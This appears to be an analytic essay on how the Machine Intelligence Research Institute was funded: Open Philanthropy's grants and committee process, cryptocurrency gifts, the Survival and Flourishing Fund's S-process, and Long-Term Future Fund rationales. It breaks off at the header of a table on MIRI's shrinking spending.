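The share for 2017 looks high because Open Philanthropy paid late in the year for work that MIRI would mostly do in 2018. Over all six years, it paid MIRI $14.76 million, or 52 per cent of the $28.1 million MIRI spent, which is very close to the share set by its rule.

These figures also explain the gap of about $0.7 million between the four main grants and the total that MIRI listed in November 2021. The four grants total $14.07 million without the $540,000 increase and the $150,000 retraining project. Adding those brings the total to $14,756,250, within $1,800 of MIRI's figure, so about $14.76 million is the better estimate of what Open Philanthropy had given to MIRI itself.

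### A committee that voted on amounts

In 2019 and 2020, a new committee set the grant amounts for some of Open Philanthropy's largest recipients in effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways to give and work. Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes the process. The members were Open Philanthropy staff and trusted outside advisers who knew the organisations. They read material that each organisation submitted and met to discuss it, including how much more money each could use. Each member then proposed how to divide a fixed budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged these proposals to set the grants.

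Averaging gives more weight to a strongly held minority view than an ordinary vote does. If three of five members want to give an organisation nothing and the other two want to give it $5 million, a majority vote would give it nothing, but the average is $2 million. Open Philanthropy chose this method to leave room for individual judgment. It had found it hard to decide how much each organisation should get, and hoped that involving more people would make the amounts depend less on one person's opinions.

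With this method, Open Philanthropy also had no single line of reasoning to publish. One member might have admired "Logical Induction", while another might have wanted to support people who had recognised the problem early. In both years, Open Philanthropy said only that it saw the pros and cons much as it had in its earlier explanations, and that the committee's combined judgments had determined the amount. It did not publish a new review of MIRI's research.

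Open Philanthropy's last public assessment of MIRI's research therefore dates from October 2017. By 2020 MIRI was keeping most of its research private, so Open Philanthropy's largest grant to MIRI paid mainly for work that outsiders could not judge. Committee members may have seen some of this work, since organisations sent them material, but Open Philanthropy did not say whether they had.

Open Philanthropy admitted that it was not vetting these organisations as thoroughly as it would have liked, and that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. This mattered especially to MIRI's donors, who had little other evidence to judge by because the new research was private. The $7.7 million showed that a small group of well-informed people thought MIRI worth supporting, but it was weak evidence that the new research was going well.

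### Ben Delo's share

Open Philanthropy had planned to pay for part of the 2020 grant with money from Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency trading platform BitMEX. Delo wanted to protect future generations and had agreed to give Open Philanthropy about $5 million a year at first to distribute as grants. MIRI announced that $1.46 million of its grant, or 19 per cent, came from this partnership.

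Delo then faced legal charges, and Open Philanthropy abandoned the plan. Open Philanthropy later said that it had never received any money from him and that its main funders, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had paid MIRI the full amount. Good Ventures' *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2020)* lists the grant as $6,243,750, which excludes Delo's intended share. Adding up Good Ventures' listed grants to MIRI therefore gives a total that is $1.46 million too low.

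### Why the support stopped after 2020

The 2020 grant was Open Philanthropy's last known general support grant to MIRI. In July 2022 Open Philanthropy's total was still just over $14.7 million, about the same as after that grant. The later rise in MIRI's own figure for Open Philanthropy may reflect grants for AI Impacts. Neither organisation appears to have said publicly why the general support ended or whether MIRI asked for more.

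MIRI's research had become harder to support. Ten months after Open Philanthropy awarded its largest grant to MIRI, the *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) reported less concrete progress than expected on the research directions announced in 2018, and said MIRI was scaling them back. In *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Malo Bourgon described the research programme as in transition and expected MIRI to spend between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. MIRI had enough money to look for a new approach, but it no longer had the plan that the committee had presumably considered.

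MIRI also needed the money much less. Cryptocurrency gifts in 2021 brought its net assets to $29.6 million, enough for more than four years of spending at that year's rate. A funder that considered room for more funding had little reason to add to this when its two-year grant ran out. The committee closed in February 2022, and two of Open Philanthropy's teams took over its work.

MIRI's large reserves are the best explanation for the lack of a grant in 2022, but they explain less about later years, since by the end of 2024 MIRI had only enough for about 2.3 years at that year's rate of spending. MIRI had also made communications and policy its priority. This work was quite different from the mathematics Open Philanthropy had reviewed, so Open Philanthropy would have needed a new case for supporting it. Moskovitz, whose fortune had paid for the earlier grants, gave MIRI $10 million in early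 2026, according to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026).

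## Cryptocurrency gifts of 2017–18 and 2021

While Open Philanthropy was funding MIRI, people who had grown rich on cryptocurrency gave MIRI more money. Their large gifts on record come to about $2.4 million in 2017, $1 million in 2018 and $20 million in 2021, compared with about $14.8 million from Open Philanthropy over six years. Open Philanthropy made its grants after reviews and committee votes, while the cryptocurrency donors published no reviews.

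### Why MIRI's readers held cryptocurrency

Many LessWrong readers heard about Bitcoin, the first cryptocurrency, when it was nearly worthless. Its anonymous inventor wrote about it early on to Wei Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory. Hal Finney, the first person besides the inventor to make a Bitcoin transaction, wrote for LessWrong. The blogger Scott Alexander tells this history in *A LessWrong Crypto Autopsy* (2018).

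The first LessWrong post about Bitcoin appeared in early 2011, when a coin cost 91 cents. People there argued for buying a few coins even though Bitcoin would probably fail. Ten coins cost about $10 and were worth $116,000 when Alexander wrote, so buying them made sense for anyone who saw more than about a one in 10,000 chance of such a rise. Many of MIRI's supporters reasoned similarly about AI, accepting a high chance of achieving nothing for a small chance of preventing a catastrophe. People who disliked such arguments were less likely to buy Bitcoin in 2011 or give to MIRI.

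Most readers didn't act on the advice, but MIRI needed only a few very rich supporters. In a survey from December 2017, 15 per cent of the people who had found Alexander's blog through LessWrong had made over $1,000 from cryptocurrency, compared with 9 per cent of all his readers. Three per cent of the LessWrong group had made over $100,000. Alexander thought this was mediocre for people with such an early start. He gave no figures for similar groups, such as programmers in Silicon Valley, so the survey doesn't show that LessWrong readers did unusually well.

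American tax law also gives people a reason to donate coins instead of selling them first. Suppose a donor bought ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, for $1,000 several years ago, and it is now worth $101,000. Selling it could cost up to $23,800 in federal tax on the $100,000 gain, leaving $77,200 to give. If the donor gives the ether itself, MIRI can sell it tax-free and keep the full $101,000. Donors who have held their coins for more than a year can also deduct the full value from their taxable income, although the deduction can usually cover only 30 per cent of one year's income and the rest must wait for later years.

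These rules explain American donors' gifts better than they explain the largest gifts. MIRI counted its biggest ether gift of 2017 as international, and the investor who gave a similar amount in 2018 was in Canada. Vitalik Buterin, Ethereum's co-founder, is Canadian. These donors had become much richer within a few years, which probably mattered more than any tax rule.

### The gifts of 2017

On 30 May 2017 MIRI received a surprise gift of $1.01 million in ether, which it announced in *Updates to the research team, and a major donation* (2017). It was the largest gift MIRI had received.

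MIRI set three targets for its drive that December. With $625,000 it could hire as planned in 2018 but would probably have to slow or stop hiring in 2019. With $850,000 it could roughly double its research staff over two years. With $1.25 million it could hire faster than planned, pay higher salaries and still keep an 18-month runway. MIRI's *Fundraising success* (2018) reports that the drive raised $2,504,625 from 358 donors, twice the highest target.

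About 66 per cent of this, or $1.65 million, came in cryptocurrency. Buterin gave ether worth about $764,000 near the end of the drive. Christian Calderon gave $367,575 in bitcoin, and the professional poker players Dan Smith, Tom Crowley and Martin Crowley gave about $300,000 in matching funds, also in bitcoin. The remaining third, about $850,000 in ordinary money, almost exactly equalled the second target. It was therefore enough to fund the planned expansion, although the poker players' match may have prompted some of those donations.

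MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that MIRI raised $5.85 million in 2017, more than two and a half times its 2016 total. About 42 per cent was cryptocurrency, nearly all of it from the anonymous investor, Buterin, Calderon and the poker players. Excluding cryptocurrency and Open Philanthropy's $1.25 million, MIRI raised about $2.1 million, only about 15 per cent more than the equivalent figure for 2016.

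### Two anonymous investors

In September 2018 MIRI (2018) announced a $1.02 million gift from a donor it called "Anonymous Ethereum Investor #2", who gave through a fund that offers Canadian donors tax relief. The Long-Term Future Fund gave $489,000 at about the same time. These two gifts made up nearly half of what MIRI received in 2018, excluding its year-end drive and Open Philanthropy's payments.

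MIRI's pages conflict on which of the two investors gave again in 2021, making the largest gift in its history. *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin*, which announced the gift, identifies the donor as the person who gave $1.01 million in 2017. MIRI's page of largest contributors instead lists one investor as giving in 2018 and 2021 and a different one as giving in 2017. The second version may be a correction, since MIRI has kept that page up to date and carefully separates the donors on it. The donor's total is about $16.6 million either way.

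If that page lists donors strictly by size, the 2017 investor must also have given a little more than the one known gift.

### What the expansion paid for

MIRI had decided to change its research before the first of these gifts arrived. It published its new strategy a few weeks before the ether gift of May 2017, and Benya Fallenstein had started an earlier version of the new work in about 2015. The money mainly determined how far MIRI could pursue that work.

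Most modern AI systems learn by gradient descent. Software measures a network's errors on examples, works out how a small change to each of the network's numbers would affect those errors, and adjusts all the numbers slightly to reduce them. After very many of these steps the system may work well, but nobody has designed what goes on inside it. MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains that MIRI was looking for another method that could produce equally general systems whose workings people could understand from the start. MIRI also wanted to test some alignment problems in software. It didn't expect its methods to compete with ordinary machine learning on speed, or to classify photographs of cats any time soon.

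Engineers could help with this research, while agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. MIRI could therefore use much more funding, and it dropped its earlier plan to stop growing at 13 to 17 researchers. In December 2017 it said it could keep using more money as long as it could find suitable people. It planned to hire about ten more research staff over two years, mostly software engineers.

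The first engineers were Jesse Liptrap, who had worked at Google, and Nick Tarleton, from a search startup. Buck Shlegeris and Ben Weinstein-Raun followed in 2018. By that November MIRI had added only two researchers towards its goal of ten, but it had found other uses for the extra money (MIRI 2018). That year it ran eight all-expenses-paid workshops for computer scientists interested in AI risk. It also expanded its summer internship programme, renovated offices and raised the pay of staff who had accepted low salaries to save it money. One workshop participant had become a full-time researcher, and about ten more were good candidates.

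A year later, MIRI (2019) reported that it had added eight researchers and that a ninth was due to start in February 2020, bringing the team to 20. Hiring was close to the plan, but MIRI spent $6.05 million in 2019, far more than the $3.5 million it had forecast in 2017.

In 2015 MIRI expected additional researchers to cost less than the average, but they cost more. In 2017 it spent about $190,000 for each of the roughly 11 researchers it had at the end of the year. By 2019 it had eight more researchers and was spending $3.9 million more a year, or about $490,000 per additional researcher. Part of the increase went to workshops and offices that might have helped MIRI grow further, and some of those costs were one-time.

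MIRI's spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020, partly because it moved staff out of Berkeley during the pandemic. It had planned to hire about ten more researchers by the end of 2021, but in December 2020 Nate Soares told supporters that the main research project had largely failed. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the theory behind it was wrong. He also thought the work was moving too slowly, given how soon very capable AI might arrive. According to MIRI, some of the staff on the project left, while others tried to rescue parts of it.

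The gifts also made it easier for MIRI to keep its research private. MIRI had not adopted this policy earlier partly because it knew secrecy would make fundraising harder. By 2018 it considered money less of a constraint. Large donors who did not ask to see results had made it less dependent on small donors, who might have asked for them.

### How much reached agent foundations

MIRI did not publish how it split its spending between agent foundations and the new research. It called agent foundations a major focus throughout, but the new research was its largest focus. In 2018 it was still hiring for agent foundations, though "at a much slower pace" than for engineers.

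By mid-2017, before most of the new money arrived, MIRI had gained Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Abram Demski and Marcello Herreshoff, according to MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017). Demski and Eisenstat later did much of the published work on agent foundations with Scott Garrabrant. The researchers MIRI announced in 2018 and 2019 were mostly programmers. Evan Hubinger, who joined in 2019, did theoretical work, but much of it was about the safety of machine learning systems.

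As a rough guess, four to six of MIRI's 20 researchers in 2020 worked mainly on agent foundations. If spending was proportional to headcount, their work received 20 to 30 per cent of the budget, or about $1.5–2.3 million. From 2013 to 2016, when MIRI worked mainly on mathematics, its whole budget averaged about $1.3 million a year. Agent foundations therefore probably received at least as much money in 2020 as before, though a smaller share of the budget.

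It is harder to tell whether the extra money produced more mathematics. MIRI rated its own public progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). Its rating for work on how an agent should model a world that contains it fell from 5 in 2016 to 2 in 2017. The ratings stayed at 3 for decision theory and at 4 for trusting successors and other systems. The drop partly reflects a strong 2016, when "Logical Induction" came out, and MIRI had predicted the 2.

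The researchers did produce substantial work later. In 2020 Garrabrant published Cartesian frames, which describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its surroundings. The usual model starts with such a boundary and specifies what crosses it, while Cartesian frames allow the same situation to be divided in several ways. A team, for example, can count as one agent or as several agents who are part of one another's surroundings.

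Vanessa Kosoy, a research associate, and Alex Appel developed infra-Bayesianism, a theory for reasoners who may not have considered the true explanation of what they see. An ordinary probabilistic reasoner spreads its belief over a list of complete explanations, and may do badly if the right one is missing. An infra-Bayesian reasoner can hold a partial belief, such as that a coin lands heads between 40 and 60 per cent of the time, and choose the action with the best worst-case result. It would decline a bet that costs 45 cents and pays $1 on heads, because the bet might be worth only 40 cents. MIRI considered these two theories its most interesting public work of 2020, the year it gave up on its main project.

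### Twenty million dollars in May 2021

The largest gift came when MIRI had no main research plan. The anonymous investor gave 3,001 MKR, a token whose holders vote on the rules of MakerDAO, which issues a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar. MIRI sold the tokens for $15,592,829, or about $5,200 each. It could spend at most $2.5 million of this a year from 2021 to 2024, and the remaining $5,592,829 became available in 2025.

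MIRI compared the arrangement to "a multi-year grant", though a funder who pays in instalments can usually decline to renew. This donor had already given the full amount, so MIRI did not have to report good results to receive the later money. Once MIRI had sold the tokens, it also faced no risk from the price of MKR, which had fallen below $1,000 by the end of 2022. At that price, the same tokens would have brought in less than $3 million.

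The limit meant MIRI could not spend all $15.6 million at once on a large new team or a set of prizes, but it does not seem to have held back any actual plans. MIRI had net assets of $29.6 million at the end of 2021, roughly $16.5 million of which was not subject to the limit, and it spent less in 2022 than in 2021. The main effect was to save over a third of the gift for 2025, by which time MIRI's agent foundations team had left and it was working mostly on communications and policy.

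Buterin gave MIRI 1,050 ether, worth $4,378,159, just before it announced the MKR gift. His earlier gift was probably about 1,000 ether at late December 2017 prices, so he gave nearly the same number of coins, but they were worth almost six times as much. That week he also gave other charities novelty coins with a nominal value of over $1 billion, and their price dropped sharply when the news spread. MIRI was better off with ether, which many more people were willing to buy.

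The two gifts made up 78 per cent of MIRI's income in 2021 but had little visible effect on agent foundations. MIRI later explained that it had supported the team on a smaller scale in 2021 and 2022, keeping it the same size and not trying to expand it. MIRI clearly had enough money to hire more mathematicians if it had wanted to.

### Giving that followed the market

MIRI's income rose sharply in three years when cryptocurrency prices were booming. The amounts below are in millions of dollars.

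| Year | Large cryptocurrency gifts | Approximate share of money received | Income that year | Income the next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Jed McCaleb, 0.5 | 33% | 1.72 | 1.13 |
| 2017 | Four gifts, 2.4 | 42% | 5.94 | 5.71 |
| 2021 | Anonymous investor and Buterin, 20.0 | 78% | 25.56 | 1.91 |

The effect of prices is clearest in the 2017 and 2018 drives. Ether fell from about $750 at the end of 2017 to about $130 a year later. Cryptocurrency holders gave $57,000 to the 2018 drive, only about 6 per cent of the total, which MIRI's *Our 2018 Fundraiser Review* (2019) attributed to the lower prices. Other giving rose slightly, from about $850,000 to $895,000. The drop in cryptocurrency gifts therefore explains the whole fall of $1.55 million between the two drives.

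Income collapsed in 2022 partly because MIRI had not run a fundraising drive since 2019. MIRI (2024) explained that it had not needed one after the support of 2020 and 2021 and the cuts to its research. Its large reserves also left donors with little reason to give, whatever the price of ether.

A charity is usually safer with many donors than with one, but this helps less when the donors' wealth depends on the same few assets. MIRI knew cryptocurrency gifts were unreliable. It left large surprise gifts out of its targets in 2017 and began aiming for 18 months of runway instead of 12. Still, it used part of the windfall to hire staff it would have to pay every year. In 2019 it spent $1.3 million more than it took in, and it came out slightly ahead in 2020 only because of its largest grant from Open Philanthropy.

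In an experiment during the 2018 drive, the Ethereum company WeTrust divided a pool of matching money using a model that rewarded the number of cryptocurrency donors more than their wealth. Buterin had designed the model with the economists Zoë Hitzig and Glen Weyl. A charity's total is the square of the sum of the square roots of its gifts. If one person gives 4 ether, there is no match, but if four people give 1 ether each, the total is 16, of which the match provides 12. When the pool is too small, every charity's match shrinks. MIRI had 64 qualifying gifts, almost three times as many as the next charity, and won over 91 per cent of the matching money, though the whole campaign brought in only a little over $31,000.

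None of the large cryptocurrency donors is known to have published an assessment of MIRI's research or asked for one, though a donor may have looked into it privately. Funding without a formal assessment had advantages for research that might take years to show results. Open Philanthropy's long review had taken up a lot of staff time without settling its doubts, so a donor who already believed in the work could save both sides a lot of work.

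The disadvantage of large gifts was that they gave other people little evidence of whether the work was going well. MIRI grew to 20 researchers because of a private project that its leaders gave up on about three years after the hiring push began. A funder that released money in stages might have asked for a concrete result before paying for the second ten researchers. That might also have been a mistake, since Soares still thought in 2019 that the project was on a productive track. Cryptocurrency donors remained interested after the project failed, and a different ether investor gave $2.9 million in 2026.

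### The money from Alameda Research

Alexander, who wrote about LessWrong's early interest in Bitcoin, later gave a speech, *The Inevitable Speech About Crypto*, that thanked Buterin, Jaan Tallinn and McCaleb for supporting MIRI and similar groups, then turned to the industry's Ponzi schemes. MIRI had a small connection to the industry's most famous fraud through Alameda Research, a trading firm co-founded by Sam Bankman-Fried. Alameda gave MIRI $132,226, apparently in 2020 or early 2021. MIRI also sold the firm some donated MKR in 2021, because the tokens were hard to convert into dollars on an ordinary exchange.

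Alameda went bankrupt in November 2022 along with Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, and a jury later convicted him of stealing billions of dollars from FTX's customers. In such cases, federal law lets the bankruptcy estate try to recover gifts made up to two years earlier, and state law often allows up to four. Alameda's gift may have fallen within those limits. Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center (ARC) had received a grant from FTX's charitable fund and returned it to the bankruptcy estate after deducting its legal and administrative costs, according to ARC's *Funding from FTX*. MIRI does not appear to have said publicly whether it returned Alameda's money. In April 2026 MIRI still listed Alameda among its past contributors, with the full amount.

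## Jaan Tallinn's money and the funds that passed it on

Jaan Tallinn first supported MIRI under his own name, for example by offering to match other people's donations in the winter of 2010–11. He admitted to Karnofsky in 2011 that he knew little about the institute's research. Later, most of his money reached MIRI first through BERI and then through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). By 2025 he was funding more than 80 projects in a single round of grants, too many for him to study himself.

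Andrew Critch, who co-wrote "Logical Induction", founded the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) in 2017, according to the EA Forum's page on it. He then established the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) with Tallinn's support and helped design its method of choosing grants, the S-process.

### BERI's grants

BERI mainly gives free services to university groups that study threats to humanity's survival, but for a few years it also made grants to other organisations. By July 2022 it had received over $7 million from Tallinn, about twice as much as from Open Philanthropy.

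BERI gave MIRI $1,101,000 in total. MIRI announced the largest grant, of $600,000, in April 2019, and another $300,000 followed in 2020. The remaining $201,000 must have come at other times before November 2021, when MIRI's list of contributors showed the full amount.

MIRI had expected the 2020 grant to be $600,000 as well, and had included that sum in its reserves estimate. The $300,000 shortfall would have covered about two weeks of its work that year. MIRI announced the smaller grant together with Open Philanthropy's $7.7 million, so the shortfall hardly affected its plans.

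By then, Tallinn's money was moving to SFF, which BERI had started in 2019 with a grant of about $2 million. SFF recommended $883,000 for MIRI in its two rounds of 2020. Together with BERI's $300,000, that was almost twice what MIRI had expected from BERI alone.

### How the S-process divides the money

The Survival and Flourishing Fund calls itself a "virtual fund". It collects applications and organises a regularly changing group of independent assessors, while donors such as Tallinn provide most of the money. The "S" in S-process stands for "simulation", because software lets the assessors and the donor see how the grants would change if they changed their judgments.

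Each assessor estimates how much good each further dollar would do for every applicant. The estimates usually fall as the amount rises, because a group spends its first money on its most important work. The assessors then discuss the applicants and revise their estimates. The donor makes similar estimates of the value of letting each assessor direct a first sum of money, then a second, and so on.

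The software then allocates the money in small steps. At each step, it picks the assessor the donor would most like to give the next sum to, and assigns that sum to the applicant where this assessor thinks it would do the most good. It takes into account what the applicant has already been allocated through other assessors. Once all the money is allocated, the donor can still adjust the results.

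Suppose Tallinn has $200,000 for two applicants, a group doing mathematical theory and a laboratory that tests AI systems. He trusts two assessors, Ann and Ben, equally. Ann rates the theory group highly, and Ben thinks its work is worthless. They give these values to each further $50,000:

| | Ann: theory group | Ann: laboratory | Ben: theory group | Ben: laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First $50,000 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 10 |
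| Second $50,000 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 9 |
| Third $50,000 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Fourth $50,000 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 7 |

Ann directs the first $50,000 to the theory group, and Ben directs the next $50,000 to the laboratory. On Ann's second turn, she values another $50,000 at 8 for the theory group and 5 for the laboratory, which already has Ben's money. She chooses the theory group again and Ben chooses the laboratory again, so each applicant ends up with $100,000.

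If Ann and Ben had to agree on a single set of values and averaged theirs, the theory group would get nothing. Its first $50,000 would have an average value of 4.5, while even the laboratory's fourth $50,000 would be worth 5. Requiring both of them to approve each grant would have the same result.

Open Philanthropy's committee averaged the amounts its members proposed, which gives more money to projects that only a minority supports. If Ann and Ben had the whole $200,000 to divide this way, Ann would propose $100,000 for each applicant and Ben would propose $200,000 for the laboratory, so the theory group would get $50,000. The theory group gets $100,000 under the S-process because Ann can see that Ben is already paying for the laboratory, and can spend her whole share on the group he rejects.

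Ann's influence still depends on Tallinn. If he trusted Ben enough to let him direct three of the four steps, the theory group would get only $50,000.

The S-process suits research like agent foundations, about which well-informed people disagree sharply. Someone like Paul Christiano, who tended to be the most optimistic of Open Philanthropy's advisers in 2016, could have used it to send MIRI money, needing to persuade only the donor who gave him a share to direct.

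The same feature lets through bad projects that have one enthusiastic supporter. SFF says its grants do not represent the assessors' average opinion, and it lets assessors publicly disown a recommendation, as they did for two applicants in 2025, neither of them MIRI. To other donors, an SFF grant is therefore a sign that at least one assessor was keen on the work, not that the group as a whole was.

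### What SFF gave MIRI

SFF's list of grants separates grants to MIRI from those MIRI receives as fiscal sponsor of AI Impacts and of a research programme led by Sam Eisenstat, who had worked on agent foundations at MIRI. The amounts are in thousands of dollars.

| Round | MIRI itself | AI Impacts | Eisenstat's programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2019 | – | 70 | – |
| First half of 2020 | 340 | 60 | – |
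| Second half of 2020 | 543 | – | – |
| First half of 2021 | – | 303 | – |
| Second half of 2022 | – | 546 | – |
| Second half of 2023 | – | 341 | – |
| 2024 | 54 | – | 103 |
| 2025 | 1,607 | – | 593 |
| 2026 | – | 351 | 500 |
| Total | 2,544 | 1,671 | 1,196 |

SFF has recommended more money for the two sponsored projects than for MIRI itself. Another fiscal sponsor, Ashgro, shared Eisenstat's 2024 grant and was to receive half of the 2025 one.

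All but $40,000 of the $2.54 million for MIRI came from Tallinn, either directly or through the money that BERI had used to start SFF. Jed McCaleb gave the remaining $40,000 in 2020. Other donors paid for a larger share of the sponsored work. In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz provided $239,000 of the grant for AI Impacts and $435,000 of the grant for Eisenstat.

MIRI received nothing for itself from SFF from 2021 to 2023. SFF lists only successful applicants, so MIRI may not have applied. After the cryptocurrency gifts of 2021, it would have struggled to argue that it needed the money. MIRI is also missing from SFF's 2026 list, and Moskovitz gave it $10 million that year.

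These grants also help explain MIRI's list of its largest contributors. Between November 2021 and April 2026, Tallinn's personal total on the list rose by exactly $546,000, the size of the 2022 grant to AI Impacts. The Future of Life Institute's total rose by exactly $162,000, the amount it contributed to the 2023 grant to AI Impacts. MIRI evidently includes gifts to AI Impacts in its donors' totals and counts some of SFF's grants under Tallinn's name. This makes it more likely that gifts to AI Impacts also account for the unexplained rise of $1.17 million in Open Philanthropy's total.

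### Who wanted to fund MIRI in 2025

In 2025 the S-process worked much as it does in the example. Twelve assessors took part, six in a main track and three each in tracks for fairness and freedom projects, though many also assessed applicants outside their own track. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) attributes $1,561,000 of MIRI's $1,607,000, or 97 per cent, to the three freedom assessors, $46,000 to the main track and nothing to the fairness track. All of MIRI's $54,000 in 2024 had also come from the freedom track.

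SFF also distributed $3.58 million in 2025 through a simulated assessor that used the average of everyone's estimates, and none of it went to MIRI. MIRI clearly owed its grant, the third largest of the round, to a few people. The average estimates may still have given MIRI's work some value, because the freedom track's money may already have met the needs they rated most important.

The simulated assessor gave $147,000 to the research programme of Eisenstat, a former MIRI mathematician, and the main track gave it $251,000. By 2025 MIRI was working mostly on communications and policy, so the assessors as a group were more willing to add money for Eisenstat's work than for MIRI.

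Several people involved in the process had close ties to MIRI. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares, who lead MIRI, were two of the six assessors in the main track. Zvi Mowshowitz, one of the three freedom assessors, had given MIRI about $25,000 over the years, and Ethan Ashkie, who runs the company that develops SFF's software, had given about $124,000. Bourgon and Soares could have directed little of MIRI's award themselves, because the whole main track gave it only $46,000, but the assessors discuss applicants with one another. In a field this small, the people who know an organisation best are often its friends or former colleagues, who understand work that an outsider might misjudge but are less likely to notice when it is going badly.

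### The matching pledge

In 2025 SFF began letting applicants take some or all of their money as a matching pledge, which Tallinn would pay only as other people gave. Each applicant chose a deadline and a matching rate, between 25 cents and $4 from Tallinn for each dollar from others. MIRI chose a one-to-one rate and a deadline of 31 December 2025.

SFF first announced $1,392,000 of MIRI's award as a pledge. The other $215,000 was a "speculation grant", a smaller sum that SFF can award before a round is complete. SFF later listed the full $1,607,000 as a pledge, so MIRI had to raise the same amount from others to receive all of it. At the lowest matching rate, MIRI would have had to raise $6.4 million, and at the highest, about $400,000.

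Accepting these terms raised an applicant's rating, because the software counted the good that the outside donations would do as well as the good done by Tallinn's money. Part of MIRI's large award may therefore reflect the matching terms rather than the assessors' opinion of its work. SFF did not publish what MIRI would have received as an ordinary grant.

SFF hoped the pledges would encourage other donors and make organisations less dependent on SFF. The pledge to MIRI was a strong reason for it to hold its first fundraising drive since 2019. If the drive fully succeeded, it would bring in $3.2 million including the match, enough for about five months at MIRI's 2025 rate of spending.

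The pledge partly answers the old objection that large donors would give their matching money anyway, since under its rules MIRI would lose any money it had not matched by the deadline. But donors could not be certain that a failed match would leave MIRI with less money in the long run, because SFF lets its funders make grants outside the process and Tallinn could still have chosen to help.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's reasons

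The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) gave MIRI $788,994 in all, less than SFF did, but its managers published more about why. They explained four grants made between 2018 and 2020, totaling $678,994. LTFF does not seem to have published a reason for the other $110,000, which it gave after November 2021.

The fund later received $2.8 million of Tallinn's money through SFF. *July 2021*, by Bergal, Habryka and colleagues, reports the first payment, of $675,000. The money came too late to pay for any of the four grants.

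Nick Beckstead, who had led Open Philanthropy's review of MIRI in 2016, made the largest grant, $488,994, in August 2018. He was leaving the fund and gave away everything he still managed. EA Funds' *July 2018* (2018) shows that he set the amounts roughly by how many staff each organisation had, with somewhat more for MIRI because donors had put more money into LTFF than into the other fund he ran. He thought these organisations were much less short of money than before, so he suggested that they use the grants to save their employees' time, for example by paying for better electronics or childcare, but he left the choice to them.

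Beckstead referred readers to Open Philanthropy's published assessments for his opinion of MIRI. The biggest LTFF grant therefore relied on existing reviews, which were sceptical on balance, and included no new public judgment of the research. It went to an organisation that Beckstead did not think was in great need.

A new group of managers gave MIRI $40,000 that November after a very short application process. About a week earlier, MIRI had announced that it would keep most of its research private. EA Funds' *November 2018* (2018) called the newly announced research directions "one promising approach" and noted that MIRI believed it could use more money, but did not mention the decision to keep research private.

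### Judging research they could not read

In EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019), Oliver Habryka, one of the new managers, explained a $50,000 grant much more fully. He thought MIRI was trying to find a basic theory of intelligent agents that would explain a wide range of cases, as Alan Turing had done for computing and Claude Shannon for communication. He considered it plausible that nobody could build a safe and very capable AI without such a theory.

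The paper "Logical Induction" was his main evidence that MIRI could make progress. He had been pessimistic about MIRI's methods, and the result surprised him. He was unsure whether it would lead to further theory, but he took it as some evidence that the methods could work.

Habryka also trusted MIRI's staff because they had worked on AI safety when it offered little money or status, which he saw as a strong sign of integrity. He concluded that when MIRI did something odd that he couldn't explain, MIRI would often turn out to be right. By this argument, donors had a reason to fund MIRI's private research even if they couldn't read it.

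The argument is incomplete because people who gave up money and status for a cause are probably sincere, but sincere researchers can still choose an approach that fails. Habryka also gave more specific evidence about the staff. MIRI had hired the programmer Edward Kmett and early employees of several good start-ups, and Habryka thought its operations team was the best he had dealt with. This evidence was more relevant to whether MIRI could carry out an engineering project, but not to whether the idea behind the project was sound.

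He also pointed to other funders, including Open Philanthropy, BERI, the Future of Life Institute and Tallinn. Their support reflected fewer independent opinions than it appears to. BERI had received most of its money from Tallinn, and Open Philanthropy had said that it remained sceptical of MIRI's research. When several funders are each reassured by the others' support, a donor can easily count the same judgment more than once.

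Despite this praise, Habryka recommended only $50,000, about 6 per cent of that round's money, because MIRI was already well funded. He was uneasy about this reasoning because he suspected that a few projects do far more good than the rest, and that what makes them good, such as their staff and choice of problem, lasts as they grow. If so, a fund should keep giving to its best candidates long after they have covered their basic needs. But he wasn't confident he could identify them, and he worried that too much money could lead an organisation to hire too fast or lose its focus. He ended up confused about how much another dollar to MIRI was worth.

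In the same round, the fund also relied on MIRI's judgment when it gave $30,000 each to three independent researchers, on the understanding that MIRI's staff would assess their work.

A year later, LTFF gave MIRI $100,000, and Helen Toner, another manager, was more direct about the difficulty. She wrote in EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020) that much of MIRI's public work did not fit within an existing discipline, and that the case for it depended on guesses about how AI would develop. MIRI also kept much of its research private.

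Toner relied on the team's record, the quality of some recent hires and signs that established outside reviewers thought highly of some of MIRI's work. The best sign was that *The Journal of Philosophy*, a leading journal in its field, had accepted a MIRI paper on decision theory. This partly answered Daniel Dewey's 2017 complaint that few philosophers found MIRI's decision theory convincing.

But decision theory was part of agent foundations, and by 2020 most of MIRI's effort was going into its private engineering research. "Logical Induction", Habryka's main example, also came from the earlier mathematical work. Both managers were using published results to estimate the quality of private research, so the mathematics was helping MIRI raise money for a different kind of work. Their inference was reasonable to the extent that the same people did both, but MIRI had hired mostly programmers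 for the new project. The project had largely failed by the end of 2020, and the evidence that she and Habryka cited could not have revealed this.

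## Why MIRI closed its agent foundations team while it had money

When MIRI's main research project failed in 2020, its leaders had no other plan they believed in. MIRI received the two largest cryptocurrency gifts in its history the following year, but cut its spending anyway. In June 2024 it closed its agent foundations team, although it still had enough in reserve for about two years of spending.

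### Shrinking after the largest gifts

The amounts below are in millions of dollars. The fourth column divides MIRI's net assets by that year's spending.

| Year | Spending | Net assets at year end | Years of spending covered | State of the research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
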